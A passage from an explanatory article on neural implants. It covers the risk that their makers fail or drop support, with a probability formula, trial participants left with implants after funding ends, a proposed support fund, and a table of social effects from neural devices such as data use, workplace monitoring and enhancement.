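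| Autonomic Technologies | Nerve stimulator for cluster headaches | More than 700 | Closed in 2019 |
| Nuvectra | Spinal cord stimulator for pain | About 3,000 | Went bankrupt in 2019 |

If a company has a constant chance f each year of failing or dropping the product, the chance that a user loses support during an implant's lifetime of L years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^L

If an implant lasts ten years, a 5% annual chance that its maker fails means a 40% chance of failure over the implant's life, and a 10% annual chance means 65%. Both annual rates are plausible, because the makers of decoding implants are mostly young companies without sales.

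Patients have the most to lose if an implant stops working. Brandy Ellis, who has a brain stimulator for severe depression, told the National Academies workshop that her life would be at risk without it. She once became ill when the battery ran down completely. A healthy person whose implant failed could go back to a keyboard, but would still have the hardware in their head and might need to pay a surgeon to remove it.

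Trials pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Abidemi Bolu Ajiboye, an engineer at Case Western Reserve University, told the workshop that participants often keep their implants after a study's funding ends, and that researchers have no definitive model for caring for them. John Donoghue of Brown University thought that funding agencies share the responsibility, including for complications when a surgeon removes a device. Regulators could make companies pay into a support fund before they sell any implants. If support cost $500 a year per user, ten years would add $5,000, or 10%, to a price of $50,000. The maker would also have to deposit its designs and software, because the fund would work only if another company could make the parts.

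### Which effects need implants in healthy people?

The table lists the least invasive device that can cause each effect. A sensor is enough for effects that come from data, but those that come from surgery or stimulation deep in the brain require an implant.

| Effect | Device needed | Already observable? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies store and analyse neural data | Headband or wristband | Yes, in consumer products |
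| Employers monitor fatigue or attention | Headband | Yes, in some mines, factories and transport companies |
| Devices work worse for some groups | Headband | Yes, because of hair type and possibly age |
| People feel pressure to use a device to keep up | A headband, if it clearly worked | Not yet with neural devices, but with stimulants |
| Attackers change the stimulation | Implanted stimulator | Researchers have shown weaknesses, with no confirmed attack |
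| Makers stop supporting an implant | Any implant | Yes, among patients |
| Soldiers lose abilities at discharge | Implant in a healthy person | No |
| Implants divide society into enhanced and unenhanced people | Implants in many healthy people | No |

Forecasters fear implants more than headbands, because a worker can take a headband off at the end of a shift. An implant would stay in place and could record at home and during sleep, so the same privacy policy would expose far more of a person's life. Governments can write rules about this before healthy people buy implants, since patients already live with them all day.

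The effects in the last two rows depend on implants giving healthy people a substantial advantage. If implants reach the market but remain no better than a keyboard or a wristband, those effects may never appear, but disputes over data, monitoring and abandoned devices would continue.
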